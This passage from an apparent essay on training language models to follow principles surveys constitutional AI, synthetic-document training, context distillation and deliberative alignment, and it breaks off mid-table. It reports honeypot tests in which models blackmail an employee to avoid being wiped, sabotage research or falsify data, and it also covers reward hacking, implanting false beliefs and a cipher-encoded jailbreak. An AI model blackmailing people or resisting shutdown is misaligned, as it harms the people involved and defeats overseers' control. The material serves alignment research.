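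*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) similarly argues that fairly specific principles encode at least some of the designers' preferences, while one as general as "avoid harmfulness" encodes hardly any. At the opposite extreme, Berlin and Swanda's 300-line definitions are meant to settle each case in place of the labeller's prior views.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) reads the experiment by Kundu and colleagues as an example of a problem with all rules and principles, which is that they may become less predictable as their scope grows. Developers can publish a one-line constitution, but nobody can tell from it what the model will do. A single AI critic labels cases more consistently than a crowd of human reviewers would. Caputo adds that it may also narrow the range of meanings, since people who understand a word differently would together catch more borderline cases.

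Caputo compares the method to Ronald Dworkin's theory of how judges decide hard cases. Dworkin's judge first looks for interpretations that fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Pretraining corresponds to the first step and training with a constitution to the second. But Dworkin's judge rejects an interpretation that expresses no principle of justice, even if it fits the precedents. Pretraining has no such filter, so the critic can also draw on the prejudices in its data.

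In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), a case Caputo discusses, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a woman by appealing to the public welfare. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that Holmes went wrong by reasoning from a very general principle without checking it against narrower ones that also explained the earlier cases. "Good for humanity" is at least as general as "the public welfare", and a critic that applies it has no narrower principle to check it against.

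Caputo proposes combining principles with cases. People who propose a principle would also decide sample cases under it, and their decisions would make its meaning more definite. Caputo accepts that the model would still have to interpret. It would need some prior understanding of fairness to see what a set of fair decisions has in common, and some principle for deciding which similarities between cases matter.

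## Training on documents that describe the principles

Constitutional AI trains an assistant on answers that another model has checked against the principles. A developer can instead train a model on texts about the principles. The model may then recite the principles without acting on them, like Ryle's stupid chess player. The Pangolin experiment was an early test of whether descriptions alone can change what a model does.

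### Seven fictitious chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) described each of seven made-up chatbots in one sentence. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on these descriptions, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. Then they gave the model a question and the name of a chatbot, and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

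The prompt did not mention German, so the model could succeed only by using what it had learned about Pangolin in training. The team calls this out-of-context reasoning. The model also had to answer immediately, because writing "Pangolin answers in German" first would have reduced the task to following an instruction in its own input.

After fine-tuning on 300 copies of each description, the model's accuracy averaged at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before. The team attributes the difference to noise in the grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no rephrasing contained an example of the behaviour. Accuracy rose to 17%, which is clearly above the baseline but still low, since a model that mastered one of the seven tasks and failed the other six would score 14%.

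The team also added three chatbots with both descriptions and demonstrations, so that the model could learn that chatbots behave as described. These demonstrations further improved accuracy on the seven test chatbots when combined with paraphrases, but without paraphrases accuracy stayed at the baseline.

Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot does when asked in unfamiliar words, but they improved much less at behaving that way themselves. One reason is that small models perform these tasks badly even with the description in the prompt. A model that writes poor German gains little from remembering that it should answer in German. A model could learn from the descriptions which behaviour belonged to Pangolin, but it had to be capable of that behaviour already.

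Combining information from two documents was even harder. In one experiment, some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others stated that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%, although GPT-3 answered in German most of the time with one version of the prompt.

### Why varied wording matters

A network trained on the same sentence 300 times can reduce its prediction error to almost nothing by learning that "German" follows "The Pangolin chatbot responds in". This does not help when the prompt is a question about the weather, because that string of words never comes up. If the network trains on 300 different wordings of the sentence instead, memorizing one string is not enough to predict them all. It does better by linking Pangolin with the idea of answering in German, and this link can then affect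 other kinds of text.

Berglund and colleagues do not settle on an explanation, but another of their findings supports this one. They trained a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014." When a prompt began with the mayor of Icardsville and left the name to be filled in, the model did not produce Smith's name, because what it had learned was tied to the order of the words.

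Varying the wording of the training texts may not be enough if they are all the same kind of document. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to accept false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). Each training set had 40,000 texts, but the sets ranged from paraphrases of one description to a wide mixture of news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents. The wider mixture made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but it helped a great deal with questions that depended on the claim indirectly, such as how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its ovens.

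The same two kinds of question apply to a principle. A model can be asked directly whether it misleads people, or it can be asked something like the bereaved pet owner's question, which calls for honesty without mentioning it. A model trained only on paraphrases of "Claude does not mislead" might therefore say that it is honest but still mislead the owner by saying that nothing could have been done.

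Slocum and colleagues also compared document training with a persuasive system prompt. Both led the model to use the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. But when a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the document-trained model usually defended it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a hybrid method that trains a model on documents matching some facts listed in its prompt so that it will treat other facts listed there as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave up the facts when challenged in longer conversations.

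Document training was also fragile when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that contained it. A developer who has tested a principle in one kind of task therefore cannot assume that the model will apply it in another.

### What a description adds inside the network

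Later work with GPT-4o tested the opposite inference, from a chatbot's behavior to its name. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained the model on 300 questions and answers describing each of three chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, a version of Albatross answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had answered in one of these ways, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o often called itself Pangolin after German answers, although no training text had paired that name with an example of German. It mostly failed to name the other two. It was even less likely to call itself Axolotl after a conversation full of words beginning with vowels than with no conversation.

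In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on answers with more and more words that begin with vowels. A copy first trained on the descriptions learned this pattern more readily than one that was not. A description can therefore affect behaviour indirectly, by making later demonstrations more effective.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for what changes inside a network. In one task, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option or the risky one in many situations, without labelling which was which. The model could then report that it was cautious or risk-seeking. At a given layer, a network's activity is a list of numbers, h. The fine-tuning had the effect of replacing it with

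h + v,

where v pointed in almost the same direction whether the text was a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Such an addition is known as a steering vector. For the model that had learned to be safe, the words closest to v included "cautious", "lowering" and "reduction" in several languages. The researchers could also train v directly, without any other fine-tuning, and the model generalised as well or better.

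They suggest that the base model already represents a concept such as caution, which many of its internal processes use, and that fine-tuning amplifies this representation. Their fine-tuning tasks used examples, so the result may not extend to training on descriptions. But if documents about Claude's honesty work in a similar way, they strengthen a connection between Claude and a concept of honesty that the model learned in pretraining.

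### How Anthropic turns a constitution into training data

Anthropic applies document training to the constitution it published in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the document has to work both as a statement of ideals and as a tool for producing training data. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one gives reasons at length because Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons will apply the principles better in unfamiliar situations.

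Kutasov and colleagues describe how Claude writes documents that explain the constitution. Claude first lists about a hundred types of text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI. It then writes several documents for each subtype with the whole constitution in its input. A new copy of Claude compares every draft with the constitution and rewrites it. A scoring step then discards documents that still do not fit the constitution.

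The documents may criticise the constitution, but any words they attribute to Claude must conform to it. They avoid detailed claims about the outside world, because the model might learn invented people and events as facts. The most effective documents imitated ordinary pretraining text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. The team thinks a model learns more from such discussion than from text that only prescribes behaviour.

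The resulting corpus restates each principle as a claim about how a character behaves. For example, "Do not mislead the user" becomes a podcast in which two people discuss why Claude would not tell a bereaved pet owner something false. Writing that podcast requires knowing what the principle implies for bereaved pet owners, so Claude applies the principles while producing the data, much as the critic does in Constitutional AI.

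### Documents against conversations

In most of their document experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents, then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant. To test whether the document format mattered, they had Claude convert each set of documents into conversations in which a person asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with a lightly rephrased version of the document.

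Training on each set of documents worked better than training on its conversational version, both for questions about what the constitution contains and on a test for invented claims about it. The documents were only slightly ahead on open-ended questions about values. The team suggests that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and mostly learns from conversations how the assistant uses those facts. If the assistant in those conversations keeps asserting unfamiliar things about itself, the model may conclude that they are true, or that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values.

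Slocum and colleagues trained models on false facts, using either documents or conversations. Conversations worked less well than documents when the models were trained only on the assistant's turns, which is how developers usually do it. When the models were trained on the user's turns too, conversations worked as well as documents. The weaker result may therefore be due more to the usual way of training on conversations than to the format itself.

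### Reciting and acting

A model can memorise much of a document that describes its principles. Willison (2026) reports that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A model that can recite such a document in full might still behave badly.

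Kutasov and colleagues therefore compared recall with behaviour across many experimental models. One of their tests is a honeypot evaluation, which gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The model works as an email agent with the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can blackmail him to prevent the wipe.

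Models that recalled more of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed Kyle less often. This is good evidence that the documents did more than teach the models to quote them. It is weaker evidence that recall produces good behaviour, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both independently. In the same project, later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended answers.

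The gap between listing traits and showing them was clearer when Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's good traits. The team's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the documents taught the model to list those traits much better than demonstrations alone did, but the early versions did not reliably show the traits in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result before later versions improved on most of its behavioural tests.

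The documents seem to have been part of the problem. The team started with a short list of traits, and the generated texts forced those traits into situations where they did not belong. If nearly every training text describes a situation that calls for a trait and then shows the trait, the network can lower its penalty by learning to show the trait everywhere. The version that worked best came with explanations of how to balance the traits against one another and when not to follow them.

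### Stories about well-behaved AI

Documents about the constitution describe Claude, but a model under pressure may not behave as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model meets a scenario very unlike the ones in its safety training, it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in fiction would. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

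To change these expectations, the team generated 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution. None was specifically about blackmail. A base model trained on the stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less in the honeypot evaluations than one trained only on the conversations.

A later set of about 12,000 stories was meant to show good mental health. The AI characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes their thoughts and feelings. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large corpus of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it was still falling as the team added more text. The team does not know whether the psychological content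 matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

Stories are a less pure test of description than the sentences about Pangolin because, like the documents of Tice and colleagues, they resemble worked examples told in the third person. The other documents may also contain sample conversations with Claude. The fall from 65% to 19% therefore shows what descriptions and narrated examples can do together, but not how much descriptions would achieve alone.

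### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

After this training, the models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. Kutasov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with the Claude character. The difference remained when they added good conversational answers to the training, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

Berglund and colleagues described the underlying problem in 2023, using an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication for a serious illness. He will not look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model can learn from thousands of documents that Claude accepts being shut down, but this will not affect its behaviour unless it acts as Claude. Third-person documents teach the model facts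 about a character, and some other part of training has to teach it to play that character.

This may help explain why other results vary so much. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this, without demonstrating it, could make the behaviour more or less common.

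OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much smaller effect from training on stories and articles about assorted fictional AI systems. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini and the documents that Tice and colleagues had used on much smaller models. One version of the model trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

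On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, the versions trained on good and bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained without documents. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model whether the AI in them behaves well or badly.

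Anthropic's documents, unlike OpenAI's, describe the model's own character and the reasons for it, and Anthropic then trained its models on assistant conversations. But the two projects also used different base models, later training and tests, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

### Reading was never the only preparation

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared training on documents alone with training on documents and then demonstrations. They trained two copies of a small Llama base model, each on documents that gave a different reason for the same tastes in cheese. One set of documents explained the tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations, with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first copy preferred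 cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly.

The team found the same pattern in a test where an email agent discovers that its company may replace it. Documents followed by demonstrations cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither documents alone nor demonstrations alone reduced them nearly as much. In a LessWrong discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the team normally trains a model on documents before any chat training, but that the models in this test had already been trained for chat.

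The models in Anthropic's experiments also had some preparation of this kind. Comparing a model trained on documents and conversations with one trained only on the conversations shows how much the documents contribute, but it does not show that they would be enough without pretraining or without the conversations, which taught the model to answer people as an assistant. Askell and Carlsmith accept in the constitution that Claude will draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training.

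In the blackmail scenario, training on the documents changed how often models blackmailed Kyle, but it did not need to teach them what blackmail is. Before this training, models that chose to blackmail him often wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", and then argued that the stakes justified it. This suggests that they had already learned to recognise blackmail during pretraining.

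Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 had already learned their tasks in pretraining, and they suggest a harder test, using tasks with no examples in the pretraining data. The descriptions of those tasks would still have to use words the model had learned from human text.

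## Training on worked cases and on reasons

Documents can describe how Claude treats a bereaved pet owner, but Anthropic cares more about how Claude would act in such a case. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints a passage of Claude's constitution that puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theorizing. The reason given is that many people with little interest in moral theory handle real situations wisely. People acquire that skill by dealing with cases. A developer can train a model on thousands of cases, but someone or something must first work out the answers.

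### Practising with the instructions removed

The cheapest source of worked answers is the model itself, prompted with the principles. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this idea as context distillation. It starts from a text C, in this case the fourteen sample conversations that get a base model to act as an assistant. A copy of the model then learns to assign, without C, the probabilities that the original assigns with C. The penalty is

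L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, X is ordinary text, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match.

Context distillation trains a model to write as it would with a given prompt. Training the model on the prompt's text would have a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, because it has only learned that such lists are common. Similarly, training on "do not mislead the user" makes the model more likely to produce that sentence. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, though people who talked to both preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

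Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, compare the process to learning a friend's phone number, which you recall digit by digit at first but can type without deliberate recall after enough practice. Their model had already learned to follow instructions on many other tasks. On ten new tasks, it scored 43.4 with instructions and examples in the prompt, and 9.0 with only the raw input, where it had to guess the task. After distillation, it scored 34.7 on the raw input. Explanations of why answers were right or wrong also carried over, but mainly on tasks where they had helped the prompted model.

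A model can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform one of four tasks, depending on the number in its input. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the model mostly ignored the number. Given the wrong number, it still performed the text's usual task correctly 61% of the time. Pairing each number with different kinds of text cut this to 16%, with no loss of accuracy when the number was right. Similarly, a model that practises candour only with bereaved pet owners might learn to treat a pet's death as the cue for candour.

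In these experiments, the student learns from the prompted model's answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead had the student practise by writing its own answers without the prompt, and used the prompted model's probabilities to correct it token by token. On medical questions, a small Llama model answered 59.4% correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. It reached 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and 76.3% after practising on its own answers. The feedback came only from the prompted model, not from an answer key, so on this task the model gained more from the prompt through practice than by having it available when answering.

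### Correct actions without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour by training on cases much like their honeypot evaluations. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which a judge model found that the assistant had not taken the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% in tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

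The team also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, but this worked even worse. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such situations. Most of Anthropic's safety training at the time was ordinary chat, in which the assistant had no tools to misuse. A preference model that has not learned how a principle applies to an agent with tools is poor at identifying which transcripts follow it.

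*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written records of tool use raised the rate at which it leaked information in a similar test from 4.6% to about 24%. Filtering harmful actions out of the records made no meaningful difference, so a model can evidently pick up bad tendencies from records in which nobody does anything wrong.

### Correct actions with reasons

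Kutasov and colleagues then improved the transcripts with a form of context distillation that used temporary instructions in the system prompt. The most effective instructions described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans.

The assistant resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but it reasoned more about its values in those generated with the instructions. In a transcript generated without them, an AI that assesses damaged boats declines to sabotage a rival system after a long analysis of vessel safety and repair times, and mentions its integrity only briefly. In a transcript generated with them, an AI could falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison. It reasons that this would be deceptive, but that the comparison is unfair and it should object through the proper channels.

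Training on the new transcripts cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and expanding the dataset to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The team found similar results when it limited every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the advantage did not come from more examples. The reasons appeared in the visible response because the team had turned off the model's hidden reasoning.

Reasons probably help because an action alone is consistent with many rules, just as the pupil's exercises fit more than one number series. An assistant might decline to sabotage a rival because it would get caught, because it has a better plan, or because sabotage is wrong. A stated reason makes some of these explanations less likely. But the extra instructions also supplied particular values, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of those values.

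### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test may fix only what the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid says attackers are exploiting the delay caused by human approval, and asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without it. Claude declines to recommend a number. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the software act alone only when its actions have little impact and are easy to reverse.

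Six steps produced this dataset:

1. The team divides the constitution into sections.
2. Claude invents scenarios in which someone needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and improves it, for example by removing background that a real user would leave out.
5. Claude answers, with a temporary system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
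6. Claude reviews the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios. The resulting model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. Narrower practice may not generalise. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

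With the full process, the misbehaviour rate was about 1%. Leaving out the fourth step raised it to 2%, a difference within the margin of error, but leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the 22% before any training. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on having Claude compare a finished answer with the constitution, and encouraging Claude to follow the constitution was not enough to produce useful examples.

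Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised this data and was also the model trained on it, so the competence did not have to come from a stronger teacher, though it may have when Hermes wrote answers for Mistral-7B. Sonnet 4 could already apply the constitution when it had the relevant passage and a draft to check, and the training got it to follow the constitution without either.

Earlier models had found excuses for blackmailing Kyle. In a sample of its reasoning after this training, the model rejects blackmail as manipulative. It also rejects telling the company's leadership about his affair, which it considers using gossip as a weapon. It then accepts the wipe because the company's executives have approved it.

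### Deliberative alignment

The advice in this dataset gives reasons but need not mention the constitution. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train a model to recall written rules and reason from them before it answers. The company used this method for its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training prompt, it puts the relevant safety specification in the system prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A reward model that is also given the specification scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones. OpenAI then removes the specification and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, chains of thought and answers. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning with the same reward model to improve the model's reasoning.

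Unlike the assistant in Constitutional AI, OpenAI's model trains on chains of thought that contain the relevant rules and show how they apply to the case, so it learns both the rules and how to apply them. OpenAI argues that models trained only on labelled examples must infer the standard, which takes more data and leaves them worse at judging borderline cases.

In one example, a user writes to OpenAI's o1 model in a simple cipher, asking how a porn site can take payments that the police cannot trace, and tells it to answer without printing the decoded message. The model decodes the request and recalls the policy on helping people break the law. It reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that wanting to hide from the police suggests otherwise, and it refuses.

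OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing harmful requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and at answering harmless ones. But o1 was a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o in general, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from practice with the rules.

### Detailed rules against cases

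Later tests on open models had mixed results. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared long, detailed safety rules with a simple rule to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", accompanied by example cases. They first put each version in the prompt. They then had models generate reasoning with each version and trained them on about 500 of these examples, with no rules in the prompt afterwards. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request.

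| Guidance | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78.3 | 55.8 |
| Simple rule and cases in the prompt | 72.2 | 48.4 |
| Training on plain refusals | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Training on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 79.9 |
| Training on reasoning from a simple rule and cases | 30.5 | 78.6 |

Asking Llama to reason over rules in its prompt made it much easier to attack, but doing the same with Deepthought, a model built to reason, made it safer. Written rules may therefore help only models that already have some skill in reasoning. Training on reasoning made Llama safer but had little effect on Deepthought. Training Deepthought on plain refusals worked far better, but models trained on refusals also refused many harmless requests.

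Jin and colleagues conclude that cases are better than detailed rules. They suggest that a long list makes a model overlook hazards not on it and react to alarming words in harmless questions, such as one about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. The simple rule with cases did better in every comparison in the table, but by only about one point for Deepthought after training. The two versions also differed in rule length, so the cases may explain only part of the difference.

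People may also find it easier to agree on cases than on principles, since those who disagree about a principle can still reach the same verdict on a case. Caputo describes a project in which researchers showed experts sample cases with several possible AI responses. The experts discussed which responses they preferred and what would have changed their minds, such as learning that many of the users were minors. A model could then extrapolate from a collection of such verdicts.

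### What remains from before the practice

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested whether reasoning models can pass on their safety to small models that do not normally reason. They trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on chains of thought written by reasoning models. The students learned to reason in the same way but could still give an unsafe answer. Shi and colleagues (2025) had linked this gap to the difference in size between teacher and student. Pathmanathan and Huang found no such simple relationship, and larger teachers were not always better at making students safe.

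The failures were inconsistent. In many cases where a student's first answer was unsafe, more than half of its eight sampled answers were safe. The unsafe answers resembled the student's behaviour before training more closely than the safe ones did. When the researchers chose the answer whose internal activity least resembled that of the original model, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. Choosing answers this way still helped after further reinforcement learning.

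These student models had practised a pattern of reasoning but kept some of their old behaviour. This weakness may be greater when a model learns from another model's reasoning, since OpenAI's model learned from its own reasoning.

### Feedback that concerns the principle

The effect of practice with feedback also depends on what the feedback rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) created cases that call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, in twelve fields, such as health and law. Each case came with criteria for a good response. When these cases made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning, it outperformed a model trained only on standard tasks in 44 of 53 outside tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. A version trained only on health cases improved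 on 17 of 19 tests outside health.

The team then kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. Training on dilemmas helped only when the feedback distinguished truthful or fair answers from merely helpful ones. The trait-trained model refused more often on alignment tests (23.9% compared with 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that neither model had refused.

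A model's own principles can provide the standard for such feedback. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe how it handles a type of request, such as attempts to elicit hate speech, and separately gave it requests of that type. The same model scored, from several philosophical viewpoints, whether each response followed the stated rule, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that did. The failure rate on HarmBench fell from 15.0% to 0.5% without a substantial increase in refusals of harmless requests. Like Ryle's stupid chess player, the model could already state a good rule but needed practice in acting on it.

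### Practising with a new constitution each time

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the principles before training. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to follow whatever principles are in the prompt. The method builds on Reflect, the team's earlier procedure in which a model drafts, criticises and revises an answer.

Each training prompt came with a constitution sampled at random from 125 principles that people had proposed for AI systems, such as being friendly. Because the constitution kept changing, a model could not succeed by memorising one. In the first phase, the model drafted answers, and GPT-4.1 criticised them against the principles and revised them where necessary. The model then learned to produce the draft, the criticism and any revision itself.

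In the second phase, the model practised through reinforcement learning. It received one reward if a judge model rated its revision above its draft, and another if the judge rated its draft above the untrained model's answer. Without the second reward, the model could have made its revisions look good by writing bad drafts.

The team tested five models on sixteen principles that were not used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers followed the principles better. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with their untrained versions, which had the same principles in the system prompt. The table gives their win rates against untrained versions using Reflect, which were harder to beat.

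| Model | New principles | New principles, both versions revised | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2 | 64.6 | 57.2 | 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 85.7 |

The trained models revised more than 90% of their drafts, while some untrained ones revised far fewer. In cases where both the trained and untrained versions of a model revised, training clearly improved the revisions for Mistral, Tulu and Qwen, but the results for the two Olmo models are compatible with no improvement. The Olmo models may mainly have learned to revise more often.

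The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as Reflect's, which could have influenced the judge, but controlling for length changed their win rates little. Human raters agreed with the overall result, though they favoured the trained model slightly less often than Claude did. When both models had the new principles in their prompts, the Reflect-Reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B also won 77% of comparisons with a version trained by Constitutional AI on a fixed set of principles.

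A stronger judge helped but was not essential. After the first phase, Tulu beat Reflect 64.4% of the time. This rose to 79.7% when the untrained Tulu model was the judge in the second phase, and to 86.9% with the stronger judge. GPT-4.1 had still supplied the critiques in the first phase, so Tulu did not learn the whole procedure by itself.

### Practice with a concept or with principles

Reflect-Reasoning could have improved the models' grasp of particular concepts, such as friendliness, or their skill in applying principles generally. Results on the sixteen test principles cannot distinguish between these explanations, because those principles came from the same pool as the training principles and may have used similar concepts. Finance and medicine are a better test, since their principles came from published professional standards. Four of the five models had lower win rates in finance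 than on the general principles, but all five beat Reflect in both fields. The models had therefore learned something fairly general, probably to check a draft against each principle and fix what does not comply.

This skill still depends on concepts the model already has. Professional standards use words common in human text, and Bell and colleagues did not test principles based on invented concepts. Combining Reflect-Reasoning with Wu and Xiao's redefined words could test whether a model can revise an answer to fit a concept defined only in its prompt.

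The advice dataset of Kutasov and colleagues gave a model practice with particular values, such as honesty and respect for oversight. The model then applied these values as an agent under threat instead of an adviser, without the constitution in its prompt. Practice with a concept can thus carry over to situations very different from the training cases.

The more useful sort of practice depends on what a developer can write down in advance. If the veterinary charity later wants its chatbot to mention a local bereavement group, a model trained with Reflect-Reasoning should follow the new instruction well. But if the charity forgets to include "do not mislead the user", the model can't check its draft against that principle, and whether it answers the pet owner candidly depends on what it learned earlier about honesty.

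## Good and bad labels attached to training text

Someone at the veterinary charity might recognise a misleading answer without ever having thought to write "do not mislead the user". Conditional training uses judgments like this without turning them into a principle. A person or program scores each passage of the training text. The developer puts a "good" tag before passages that score above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest, then trains the model on all of them. At run time, the developer puts the good tag in the input, and the model continues from there. The developer can reuse the tag after training because it is part of the text, whereas a reward only scales the weight updates.

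### What a good tag can request

The effect of the tag follows from counting the same passages in two ways. The share of training text that consists of a particular continuation x with a good tag is P(x) · P(good | x), and it is also P(good) · P(x | good). Setting these equal and dividing by P(good) gives Bayes' rule:

P(x | good) = P(good | x) · P(x) / P(good).

Here P(x) is the probability of x regardless of its tag, P(good | x) is the probability that the scorer approves of x, and P(good) is the share of all continuations that the scorer approves of. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes conditional training as a direct approximation of this distribution. Ordinary internet text supplies the starting probabilities, and the scorer supplies evidence about what people prefer.

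Suppose the bereaved pet owner's question has three possible answers, and the scorer is checking for misleading statements.

| Answer | Probability without a tag | Chance of a good label | Product | Probability after the good tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
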